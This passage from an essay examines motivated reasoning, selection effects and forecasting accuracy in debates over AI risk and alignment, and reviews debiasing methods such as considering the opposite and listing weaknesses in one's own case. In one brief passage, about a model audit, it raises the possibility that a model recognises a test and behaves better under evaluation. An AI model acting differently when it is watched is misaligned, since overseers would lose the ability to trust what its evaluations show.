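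Self-interest, selection and inside knowledge could each explain this difference, just as they could explain the convenient beliefs at AI companies. Companies that need investors benefit if people expect their technology to transform the world. Academics have a motive to doubt this, because explosive growth inside a few companies would make university research much less important. The gap in knowledge may also widen, since half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models in-house if they can do AI research.

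We also can't infer from the interviews how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 86% didn't take part. Seven participants came from a search for authors who had published on subjects such as intelligence explosions, and ten more came through referrals and contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. The interviewers asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which should have widened the range of opinion but wouldn't have made the sample representative.

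Larger surveys don't show a simple effect of interest either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI experts, members of the American public and superforecasters, who were chosen for their very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. In April and May 2026, 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public. Earning a living from AI could explain why the experts were more hopeful than the public, but not why the superforecasters, who weren't chosen for any work on AI, were more hopeful than the experts.

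### Who enters the field

Sorting people into jobs by their views on AI can fill AI companies with optimists. It can also leave the AI safety field more pessimistic than the rest of machine learning, even if nobody in the field reasons badly.

Suppose there are 10,000 machine-learning researchers. One in ten puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and the rest put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. If 20% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the new field will have 200 worried members and 90 unworried ones, and their average estimate will be about 21%. A journalist who reports that 290 specialists put the risk at 21% will make it sound as if they reached that figure by studying the problem, even though they held their opinions before they entered the field.

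The field could still be right. The worried researchers may have been worried because they had thought harder about the problem. Neither group's average is a neutral reading of the evidence, because researchers outside the field are a selected group too. Some never looked at the arguments, and others looked and weren't persuaded.

An optimist who was told that most safety experts disagreed with him replied that pessimists were more likely to become safety experts in the first place. That is a good reason to give less weight to the number of experts who disagree, but it doesn't weaken their arguments. Departures also change the mix of opinion among safety researchers, as they do at the companies. Garriga-Alonso's departure would have left those who remained slightly more pessimistic on average.

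Surveys that recruit through particular communities have the same problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions from 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or that newsletter's posts on X. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outdo people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. In an earlier survey of thousands of machine-learning authors, which Field cites, only about 40% gave a catastrophe more than a 10% chance. The questions differed, but much of the gap probably comes from who was likely to see the invitation.

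### What the two sides say about each other

Surveys usually record people's conclusions without the reasoning behind them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong reconstructed the reasoning of guests who appeared on the long-form interview show the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks. Two models separately broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

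Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with the summaries, so they wouldn't have noticed anything the summaries had left out or distorted.

The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one and looked for the underlying points on which the two chains of reasoning conflicted. About 40% of these points were causal claims, 26% were forecasts and 11% were value judgements. Only 19% were factual claims, although these made up 39% of the premises. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

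These results suggest that ignorance of basic facts explains little of the disagreement among the podcast's guests, who may know more about the debate than most of Field's respondents did. The results are weaker evidence about motives. Forecasts and causal claims about future AI are hard to check, which leaves more room for wishful thinking, but honest people with different priors would also disagree about them. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why the speakers argue as they do.

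The speakers themselves were less cautious. At most six attributed the other side's optimism to denial. The exact number is unclear because the study combines two complaints, that researchers avoid the risks because they find them unsettling, and that people are complacent because no catastrophe has happened yet, which need not involve any wish. On the other side, one speaker blamed the warnings on men's status anxiety, two blamed them on science fiction and culture, and one compared them to a new religion. Counting every attempt to explain away the opposing view gives at most six on one side and four on the other, which is much closer than six and one.

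These numbers measure how often people make accusations, not how often the accusations are true. A pessimist could accuse an optimist of denial whether the optimist had refused to look at the danger or had looked carefully and found it small. If the accusation is about equally likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is almost no evidence of denial.

Academic writers do this too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify sceptical arguments by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that all the arguments are mistaken. They promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they can't in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. They also attribute the lack of urgency about AI to a lack of education. Field's correlation only weakly supports that explanation,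 and people who already agree with the literature have a motive to believe it because it makes them look better informed.

### Predictions that fit a lifetime

Predictions with dates allow a better test, because researchers can sometimes work out how a motive would shift the date. Some observers have long suspected that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called this pattern the Maes–Garreau law. Someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing has a motive to make such a prediction, since she needs it to arrive before she dies.

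In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the suspicion that people predict human-level AI will arrive shortly before their own death. If they did, a 30-year-old would give a date about 30 years later than a 60-year-old would. Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 dated predictions with the predictors' life expectancies and didn't find the expected clustering. They found instead that over a third of the predictors put AI 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. This distance may be convenient for a different reason, because it is close enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will soon prove the predictor wrong.

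The test was a good one because knowledge alone gives no obvious reason for predicted dates to follow the predictor's age so closely. But it could miss bias in a collection that mixes hopeful and fearful predictors. People who fear AI would rather it arrived after their deaths, so the two groups' biases might cancel out. The test would also be much less useful today. Half of Epoch AI's forecasters expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and most 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds can expect to live until then.

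### Forecasts that came due

Little's proof that motives and priors can look the same applies to how people change their beliefs. Scoring a forecast compares it with the right answer, which the observers in his proof didn't have, so it can show that people were wrong and in which direction.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports predictions that panel members made in November and December 2025 about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the expected 14% was equivalent to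 about two. The experts' four-year error therefore amounted to a difference of about three problems.

A longer record supports the institute's conclusion. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

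| What AI achieved | Probability from experts in the field | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are related, because a general improvement in language models would raise all of them. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000. If one cause lay behind all four, the chance of getting them all would be no lower than the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The forecasters were too cautious about AI, but their errors on the four questions may all come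 from a single mistake.

Superforecasters may have made that mistake because rapid progress is frightening and they preferred not to expect it. They may also see themselves as people who don't fall for hype. But they could just as well have underestimated AI without any such motive, because experience had taught them to expect little change. That habit usually works. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

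The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected direct air capture to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. These errors are not evidence of wishful thinking, because it could have explained the opposite error about AI too. We could attribute the actual errors to fear of AI and a desire for clean energy, but we could also have attributed an overestimate of AI to excitement about it. The forecasters might simply have failed to appreciate how much faster software improves than industrial equipment.

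Epoch AI's 421 forecasters are a useful comparison because most of them were worried about AI and expected it to advance quickly. If they wanted their fears confirmed, we would expect them to have overestimated alarming developments. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The overestimate was on a set of programming tasks, where the median forecast was 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. OpenAI later found many faulty tests among the tasks that models usually failed, which may have held the score down.

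The forecasters also underestimated several developments that would alarm a pessimist. They expected a score of 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the result was 82%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high, and it did. Some had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny, and this assumption about companies' motives made the forecasts worse.

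Their clearest error toward what they presumably wanted was about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who worry about AI would probably like the public to share their concern. But they may also have overestimated public concern because most people they know talk about AI, and Epoch AI suspects that many of them didn't think hard about the number.

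We also can't tell from these records whether to trust optimists or pessimists about alignment. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The scored questions were mostly about what AI can do, how much money it makes and how other technologies are developing, so a person could predict all of this perfectly and still be wrong about whether anyone can align a system more capable than its overseers.

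People seem to respond when AI advances faster than they expected. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The superforecasters had been further off in the 2022 tournament, so we would hope to see them change more if they care about accuracy. They may still be moving too slowly. In April and May they expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a person 3.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a model's score of 3 hours and 6 minutes was published.

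Forecasting projects could learn more about motives by asking people what they hope will happen as well as what they expect. A forecaster might want rapid progress in AI for medicine and slow progress in AI for hacking. If she overestimated the first and underestimated the second, a general habit of expecting too little change couldn't explain both errors. But she might know more about one subject than the other, so the project would need many questions and many forecasters, including people who hoped for opposite answers to the same question.

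## What evidence of bias says about whether a theory is true

Finding that a forecaster's hopes raised her estimates would show that she was biased, but not that the things she hoped for won't happen. Inferring the second from the first is the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by how someone came to believe it instead of by the reasons for it.

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named a mistake he often met "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor. People who make it assume that an opponent is wrong and then explain how he became so silly. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis says that a system of thought has to be checked like a sum, by working through it, and that one should look for the psychological cause of an error only after finding one.

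By this standard, the company researcher's salary, her picture of herself as an engineer, and her counterpart's donors have no bearing on whether AI can do alignment research. But Lewis's advice assumes that people can check the reasoning themselves. Most people who need an opinion on alignment can't, so they have to rely on experts, and then the experts' motives do matter.

### The weight of an expert's word

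Suppose a civil servant has a credence of 30% in the theory that today's alignment methods will keep working on far more capable models. She can't judge the technical work, so she asks an expert. A neutral expert would endorse the theory with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, so an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises her credence to 56%. An expert who wants the theory to be true would endorse it with probability 0.98 if it is true and 0.75 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.31, so the same endorsement raises her credence to only 36%.

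The table adds an expert who wants the theory to be false, with a bias of the same strength.

| Expert | Chance of endorsing if the theory is true | Chance of endorsing if it is false | Credence after endorsement | Credence after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56% | 6% |
| Wants the theory to be true | 0.98 | 0.75 | 36% | 3% |
| Wants the theory to be false | 0.25 | 0.02 | 84% | 25% |

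The motivated expert's endorsement is weak evidence for the theory, but it is never evidence against it. The civil servant can easily miss this if she learns about the motive late. If she took the expert for neutral and then hears that he owns shares in an AI company, her credence should fall from 56% to 36%, which undoes most of an update she shouldn't have made. If she lowers it further, to 20%, she has overcorrected, because she is treating his shares as a reason to think the theory false.

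An endorsement would count against the theory only if the expert were more likely to give it when the theory was false. This could happen if a company hired famous defenders only when its own tests looked bad. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, draw a similar distinction for a person's own faculties. An unreliable faculty tracks the truth poorly, while an anti-reliable one tends to give wrong answers. Ordinary wishful thinking makes an expert unreliable, but calling him anti-reliable requires evidence that he is more likely to endorse a theory when it is false.

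Four independent endorsements from motivated experts would provide about as much evidence as one from a neutral expert. But colleagues at the same company are hardly independent, so the civil servant would need more than four endorsements from them.

A statement against interest is stronger evidence than a neutral expert's opinion. When the expert who wants the theory to be true rejects it anyway, the odds that it is true fall by a factor of 12.5, compared with 7 for the neutral expert. But this depends heavily on the assumption that he would reject a true theory only 2% of the time. If he had another reason to reject it, such as a grudge against his employer or an audience that would welcome his resignation letter, the figure might be 5%. The factor would then be 5, less than the neutral expert's, and the civil servant would end up giving the theory an 8% chance of being true instead of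 3%.

### When both sides are biased

Each side in the alignment debate can accuse the other of motivated reasoning, but that is no reason to think the truth lies somewhere in the middle, as people sometimes conclude. Suppose one expert who wants the theory to be true endorses it, and another who equally wants it to be false rejects it. Their likelihood ratios multiply to exactly 1, so the two opinions cancel and the civil servant is back at 30%, where her other evidence had put her. If that evidence had supported 90%, she would be back at 90%.

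The charges of bias also cancel only if the biases are equally strong. If the critic turns out to be neutral, the same endorsement and rejection should lower the civil servant's estimate to 7%. Nearly everyone in the field has an incentive, but someone who dismisses all motives for that reason treats a mild preference the same as a fortune in shares.

### When the argument is enough

A reader who can follow the technical work depends much less on the expert. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who has only their word might give the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage.

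Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who also knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and the fact that it is night makes no further difference. Similarly, true claims tend to have good arguments for them, and good arguments persuade experts. Once a reader knows the argument, what the expert believes adds nothing:

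P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

Another of his examples applies well to motives, though he doesn't use it that way. If two dice add up to 7 and the first shows 6, the second must show 1. An expert's enthusiasm is like the total, and his wishes and his evidence are like the two dice. A listener who learns that the expert's wishes are strong should infer that there may be less evidence behind his enthusiasm. But if she can examine the evidence herself, his wishes no longer matter.

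This works for claims that can be checked much as a sum can. When a team reports that a training method raised a model's score, a critic with the code and the data can rerun it, whatever the team hoped to find. A long argument about whether alignment will succeed is much harder to judge separately from its author. Yudkowsky accepts that judging a step may require intuitions that take decades of experience to acquire. Herd adds in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that the large questions about AI draw on many fields and that nobody is an expert in all of them. A reader can therefore check the steps in her own field but has to take the others on trust.

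Suppose an argument has six steps that must all hold. A reader confirms four of them beyond doubt and accepts the author's figure of 90% for each of the other two, which gives the conclusion a probability of 81%. If wishful thinking raised those two figures from 70%, the probability should be only 49%. The author's bias can therefore change the estimate by 32 percentage points even though the reader has confirmed two-thirds of the steps.

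Readers also can't check what an author has left out. Yudkowsky notes that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence. One reader of his essay replied that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. The debate over how fast AI would advance once it approached human ability is an example. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that early arguments for a very fast "take-off" had significant gaps, and that a number of people became more sympathetic to a slow one after others published counterarguments. It doesn't claim that there is now a consensus against fast take-off. Someone who carefully checked the early arguments in 2005 would have found few of these gaps, because the counterarguments hadn't yet been published.

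Another reader, writing 17 years after Yudkowsky, warned that people often think they can follow a technical argument when they can't. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who understands only part of the argument may miss the flaw. She may think she is judging the argument for herself while still relying on the author's authority.

### When the bias may be one's own

Someone who suspects her own reasoning can't simply rely on checking the argument, because she would be using the suspect reasoning to check it. Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well a person has handled her other evidence. It bears on the subject itself only indirectly. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) gives the example of a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He should become less confident in the diagnosis,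 although his lack of sleep has nothing to do with what is wrong with the patient. *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (Christensen 2016) includes emotional ties and implicit biases among the sources of such evidence.

Christensen also imagines a volunteer who solves an easy logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong while they feel normal. The volunteer happens to be immune, and his answer is correct. Christensen thinks the volunteer should still lose most of his confidence, and that he has to "bracket" his reasons, or set them at least partly aside. Otherwise he could argue that his answer is obviously right and so he must be immune, and people affected by the drug could argue the same.

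A friend who knows about the drug but hasn't taken it can solve the same puzzle and stay sure of the answer. Similarly, learning of her bias should make the company researcher less confident in her plan, but it needn't affect an unbiased colleague who has worked through all the same evidence. Lewis and Christensen can both be right, because a motive can make the person who has it unjustifiably sure of a theory without refuting the theory.

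Some philosophers deny that evidence of impaired reasoning should make a person less confident in a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses a pilot, Aisha, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her instrument readings make this 99% likely. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the person feeling it. At this altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. "Steadfast" philosophers, among them Titelbaum and Smithies, think she should stay confident, since her instruments support the conclusion just as strongly as before and her altitude doesn't change how much fuel she has. Thomas Kelly objects that if people must set their evidence aside, someone who botched a calculation can make up for it just by becoming less confident. Christensen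 replies that a person who got every step right has still been more rational overall than one who didn't.

The steadfast view is partly right, because self-doubt makes people who reasoned well less accurate. But those people can't tell that they reasoned well. If every pilot at that altitude stayed 99% sure, half of them would be wrong, and some would set off across the Pacific with passengers. Steadfast optimists and pessimists about alignment are in much the same position. Each can take her own reasons as proof that the other has misread the evidence, but critics quoted in *Religious Skepticism and Higher-Order Evidence* dismiss this as blatantly question-begging.

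Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others defend a compromise that would let Aisha stay sure about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports her conclusion. Horowitz objects that Aisha could then check her past conclusions against her own beliefs, find that she had always been right, and decide that hypoxia had never affected her. Alignment researchers run a similar risk if they judge their old opinions by their current theory, and they often have little else to judge them by.

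### Which influences should cause doubt

A belief can depend on an accident without that being a reason to give it up. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, imagines a scholar who tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford. He goes to Oxford and comes to accept a philosophical distinction that he would have rejected at Harvard. If the two universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at each judge their own professors' arguments too leniently, the scholar has probably accepted arguments that are bad by his own standards, and he should be less confident. If instead the universities teach different standards and their students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks the coin toss gives the scholar no reason for doubt beyond the general worry that anyone's standards could be wrong.

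The company researcher may accept a colleague's argument that she would have found fault with if a critic had made it. By Elga's test, she should then lower her confidence. Or her job may have taught her to trust experiments more than theory. That influence seems to pass the test, unless she adopted the standard because it favours her plan, since few people's standards allow them to choose standards for the answers they give.

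Christensen and Vavova both argue that a person should revise her belief when she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. She doesn't need independent proof that her reasoning is sound before she can believe anything, and both argue that demanding it would lead to scepticism. Because feedback is scarce in alignment, that demand would leave almost nobody in the field entitled to an opinion.

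### Correcting too far

Aisha's risk of hypoxia should lower her confidence from 99% to about 50%. It shouldn't convince her that the tank is nearly empty, because hypoxia would have cast just as much doubt on the opposite conclusion. Wishful thinking, however, pushes people toward the conclusion they want, so correcting for it should lower their confidence in that conclusion. Ana, the employee whose wish multiplied her odds by 4, should go from 50% to the 20% that her evidence supports.

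But Ana doesn't know how large her bias is. A natural approach is to average the credences that might be right, weighting each by how likely it is to be right, though philosophers have found unusual cases where this fails. If Ana thinks it equally likely that she is unbiased and that her wish has had its fourfold effect, she should settle on 35%. If she assumes a tenfold effect to be strict with herself, she will end up at 9%, which is as unsupported by her evidence as an overestimate would be.

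The "masochistic prior" is the rule that, without evidence either way, the most painful option is the most likely to be true. This overcorrects for wishful thinking. People's wishes bias their beliefs but don't make painful options more likely to be true, so the correction should be only as large as the bias. The rule can still seem like a lesson from experience. A student who is failing a course would rather blame the lecturer's accent than her own inattention, and after a few such mistakes she may come to distrust every comfortable explanation.

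In the experiments with threatening patterns, always giving the painful answer would have been less accurate than the participants' judgments, despite their wishful thinking. If threatening and harmless patterns were equally common, participants would have been right about 74% of the time, while someone who always gave the painful answer would have been right only 50% of the time. Even if she gave the painful answer only when she could see nothing at all, she would have done no better than guessing at random.

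People who followed the rule would also reach different conclusions. The company researcher would have to conclude that her plan will fail. If her counterpart at the non-profit thought about his career, he would have to conclude that the plan will work, but if he thought about his daughters, he would have to conclude that it will fail.

Prudence doesn't require gloomy estimates, though people sometimes defend them as prudent. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm. Precautions certain to prevent it are worth up to 10 units. If someone raises the probability to 50% because the disaster would be terrible, she counts the harm twice, once in the stakes and once in the probability, and values the same precautions at up to 50 units.

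## Debiasing practices and the trials of them

Someone who suspects she is biased, but can't tell by how much, can change how she reasons so that her wishes have less influence, instead of guessing how far to discount her conclusions. Psychologists have run trials of a few ways to do this, mostly on students. Most of the practices alignment researchers recommend to each other don't seem to have been tested, and the one serious attempt to test a practice on people who study AI risk barely changed their views.

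The easiest remedy is a warning, but warnings alone don't seem to do much. In earlier work on the lawsuit over the motorcycle accident, Babcock and colleagues told some of the students about the bias the case tends to produce. These students' guesses were just as biased as before, and they settled no more often. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

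Asking people to be objective has also worked poorly. Taber and Lodge (2006) told participants to set their feelings aside while rating political arguments. According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, those with strong beliefs and more knowledge still showed a bias of 30–40%. Participants also wrote down their thoughts. The most committed listed more than six thoughts criticizing each argument they disagreed with, while attempts to make the best of an opposing argument averaged about half a thought.

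### Imagining the opposite result

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a more specific instruction. It asked people reading a study to consider whether they would have thought as highly of its methods if it had found the opposite. This should help people who judge unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence.

The company researcher could try it on the audit in which the newest model misbehaved much less than the one before. If she admires the audit's realistic test scenarios, she can ask whether she would have called them realistic had the model done badly. Her counterpart at the non-profit dismisses the audit because the model may have recognised the test. He can ask whether he would have raised that objection to a bad result. Asking this makes him look for a reason to treat good and bad results differently. He may have a good one, since a model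 that recognises a test is more likely to behave well than badly, so the objection does apply more to good results.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 people in all. One studied how people take in new evidence on a social issue, and the other studied how they test a first impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, gave some materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and told others only to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did.

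The writer Julia Galef recommends much the same question in *The Scout Mindset* (2021), where one of her tests is to imagine that a piece of evidence supported the other side. The 1984 experiments give that test some support. Galef also contrasts a soldier, who defends a position, with a scout, who wants an accurate map. The scout's broader attitude doesn't seem to have been tested. Herd expects it to weaken motivated reasoning by making people care less about being right, but not to remove it.

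More even ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. The unbiased reader who was 80% confident in her theory had good grounds to trust a supporting study more than an opposing one. If considering the opposite led her to rate them equally, her ratings would become less accurate. The bias that Lord and colleagues set out to correct may also have been smaller than it looked. In a well-known earlier experiment on capital punishment, they found that reading mixed evidence made both sides more extreme, but they had asked people how much their attitudes had changed instead of measuring the attitudes themselves. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, later researchers who measured attitudes didn't find the two sides moving apart. If anything, the two sides moved slightly closer together.

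It is also unclear why the practice works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of this research, describes two possible explanations. People who think of an opposing possibility may settle halfway between the two, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer. Either would help someone whose wishful thinking had led her to an extreme estimate. But Ana's wish raised her estimate from 20% to 50%, which is already halfway between "no" and "yes", so moving to the middle would leave it unchanged. A colleague whose evidence supported 95% would end up with an estimate that was too low.

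Other researchers have tested considering the opposite against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard. This could matter in alignment, where a newcomer may hear Yudkowsky's 99.5% or Carlsmith's 5% before forming her own view. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested it on experts in a real-world setting and found that listing arguments against the first number reduced its influence. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* found smaller and less consistent effects. Participants who had seen a high score for a supplier put the chance of using it again at 74%, or 68% if they had considered the opposite. Their ratings of its costs also fell, from 6.21 to 5.75, but their ratings of its service didn't change significantly. The significant differences were about a third of a standard deviation and passed the usual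 threshold only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. Participants in both papers had no reason to want the number to be right, so these results don't show whether the method works against wishful thinking.

### Listing the holes in one's own case

*Creating Convergence* reports the trial that best fits motivated reasoning, because Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a stake in one answer. They put 98 business students into 49 pairs of plaintiff and defendant. In 23 of the pairs, both students studied the case and then read in a short note that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, so judges tend to award less than plaintiffs expect and more than defendants expect. Each student then listed the weaknesses in their own case. The other 26 pairs neither read the note nor made a list.

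The lists cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Only one of the 23 pairs with lists failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26, and the pairs with lists spent about half as much on legal fees. With so few pairs, the size of the reduction in the gap is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, is about $3,000 to $31,000.

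The same standard errors imply that the two guesses in a pair typically differed by about $29,000 (root mean square) in both groups. The students who made lists disagreed as much as the others, but among them the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to make the higher guess. The lists had removed the effect of the role but left the ordinary differences between people. If the practice worked equally well in alignment, we should expect optimists and pessimists to still disagree after trying it, but it would be harder to guess from someone's employer which side she is on.

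The students might have adjusted their guesses because they had read in the note which way people err. But a warning alone had no effect in the earlier work, and the students earned marks for accurate guesses, so writing the lists probably mattered. In their replication, Hippel and Hoeppner found a much weaker bias in this lawsuit, so the lists would have less to correct.

A company researcher could write this list in ten minutes, before she estimates how likely her plan is to work. She might write that she has tried her methods only on models whose transcripts she can read, that she chose the tests herself, and that nobody has shown that the results carry over to production systems. Her counterpart might write that he expected several problems that haven't appeared, and that he has never said what result would change his mind.

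It probably matters who sees the lists. In the experiment, neither the opponent nor the judge saw them, so the students could be frank without weakening their position. A researcher who thinks her list could reach a journalist or a court has a good reason to keep it short.

### Arguing for the other side

Steelmanning means making the best possible case for a position one doesn't hold. Herd recommends it because someone trying to build a good argument wants to find support for it, which turns some of that person's biases against the others. For example, the man at the non-profit could write as persuasive an essay as possible on why alignment will succeed.

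The evidence is discouraging, though it comes from the same research on litigants. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* reports that Loewenstein and his colleagues had people write an essay about the other side's point of view, which didn't work, and that listing the weaknesses in their own case helped a bit. The reason may be that people can write a good essay for the other side and still believe they can answer every point in it, which is harder to believe after listing the weaknesses in their own case. Little and Nunnari did find that people who wrote in favour of a ballot proposition became more likely to vote for it, but most of them probably had no firm view beforehand.

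It might help to get the arguments from someone who believes them. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* tested two methods on people who had read about a study and then learned that the researchers had invented it. In one, people wrote at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis. In the other, called counter-speech, they were given three such arguments to think about. The paper's title lists counter-speech, along with awareness training, as an effective remedy. However, a belief someone picked up a few minutes ago from an invented study is much easier to dislodge than one they have worked on for ten years.

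A reader of Herd's article suggested the more demanding practice of keeping several rival pictures of AI in mind for years and continuing to develop each of them, including those one doesn't believe. This mainly counters biased framing. Someone who has filled in both Carlsmith's list of what must go wrong and Soares's list of what must go right is less likely to mistake the effect of a list's framing for evidence. Herd agreed but expected people to keep having unpleasant reactions to the pictures they liked least. Nobody seems to have tested this practice.

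### An afternoon's training

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single session of training could reduce several common biases. Some people played a computer game, and others watched an instructional video. The games gave players practice at problems that tend to produce each bias, and then told them individually how biased their answers had been. The abstract of *Debiasing Decisions* gives a minimum for the reduction in bias with each kind of training:

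| Training | Reduction straight afterwards | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | At least 31.94% | At least 23.57% |
| Video | At least 18.60% | At least 19.20% |

People also improved on kinds of problems the training hadn't covered. But they knew they were being tested, and the tests came shortly after a lesson or in a follow-up to it.

Sellier et al. (2019) looked for an effect of debiasing training when people weren't expecting to be tested. They gave business students a training game about confirmation bias, and one of the students' courses included a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The timetable determined whether a student played the game before or after the case, and nobody told the students that their solutions would be used to measure bias. *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (Bownds, 2019) reports that, among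 the 290 students, those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the worse solution, which confirmed the hypothesis they started with. Their written answers suggested that they had tested that hypothesis in a less one-sided way.

This is encouraging, but PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* points out that the result comes from a single field experiment. It also argues that the training didn't make people overcorrect, since they chose the best solution more often. The case can't really show that, because the confirming solution was the wrong one, and a student who had merely learned to distrust whatever confirmed his hypothesis would also have done well. Ruling this out would take a second case where the obvious hypothesis was right.

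The students also had no particular reason to want the hypothesis to be true. A researcher who runs only the tests her theory should pass might learn from such a game to run others. It is less clear that the game would help her accept the results if her career depended on them.

### Planning for the unwelcome answer

Yudkowsky's *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008) deals directly with the fear of a conclusion. In his method, one first admits which idea is frightening. One then accepts it as a premise, without listing reasons why it can't be true, and imagines in detail what the world would be like and what one would do. One goes back to the evidence only after that. He gives the example of someone who may lose her job. She will find it easier to judge the chance of a layoff fairly once she has worked out how long her savings would last and looked at what other jobs there are.

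For the company researcher, the frightening idea is that AI can't do the alignment research her plan requires. She could suppose this is true and plan her next year. Perhaps her skill at running experiments would help a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and she might have to tell her manager that she no longer believes in the project. Her counterpart could suppose that alignment is going well, and work out which of his donors would stay and what else he knows how to do.

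Yudkowsky seems to have done something like this by accident. While he still wanted to hasten superintelligence, he began working on AI morality in case his main view was mistaken. By his own account, this work gave him a position to fall back on when he later gave up that view.

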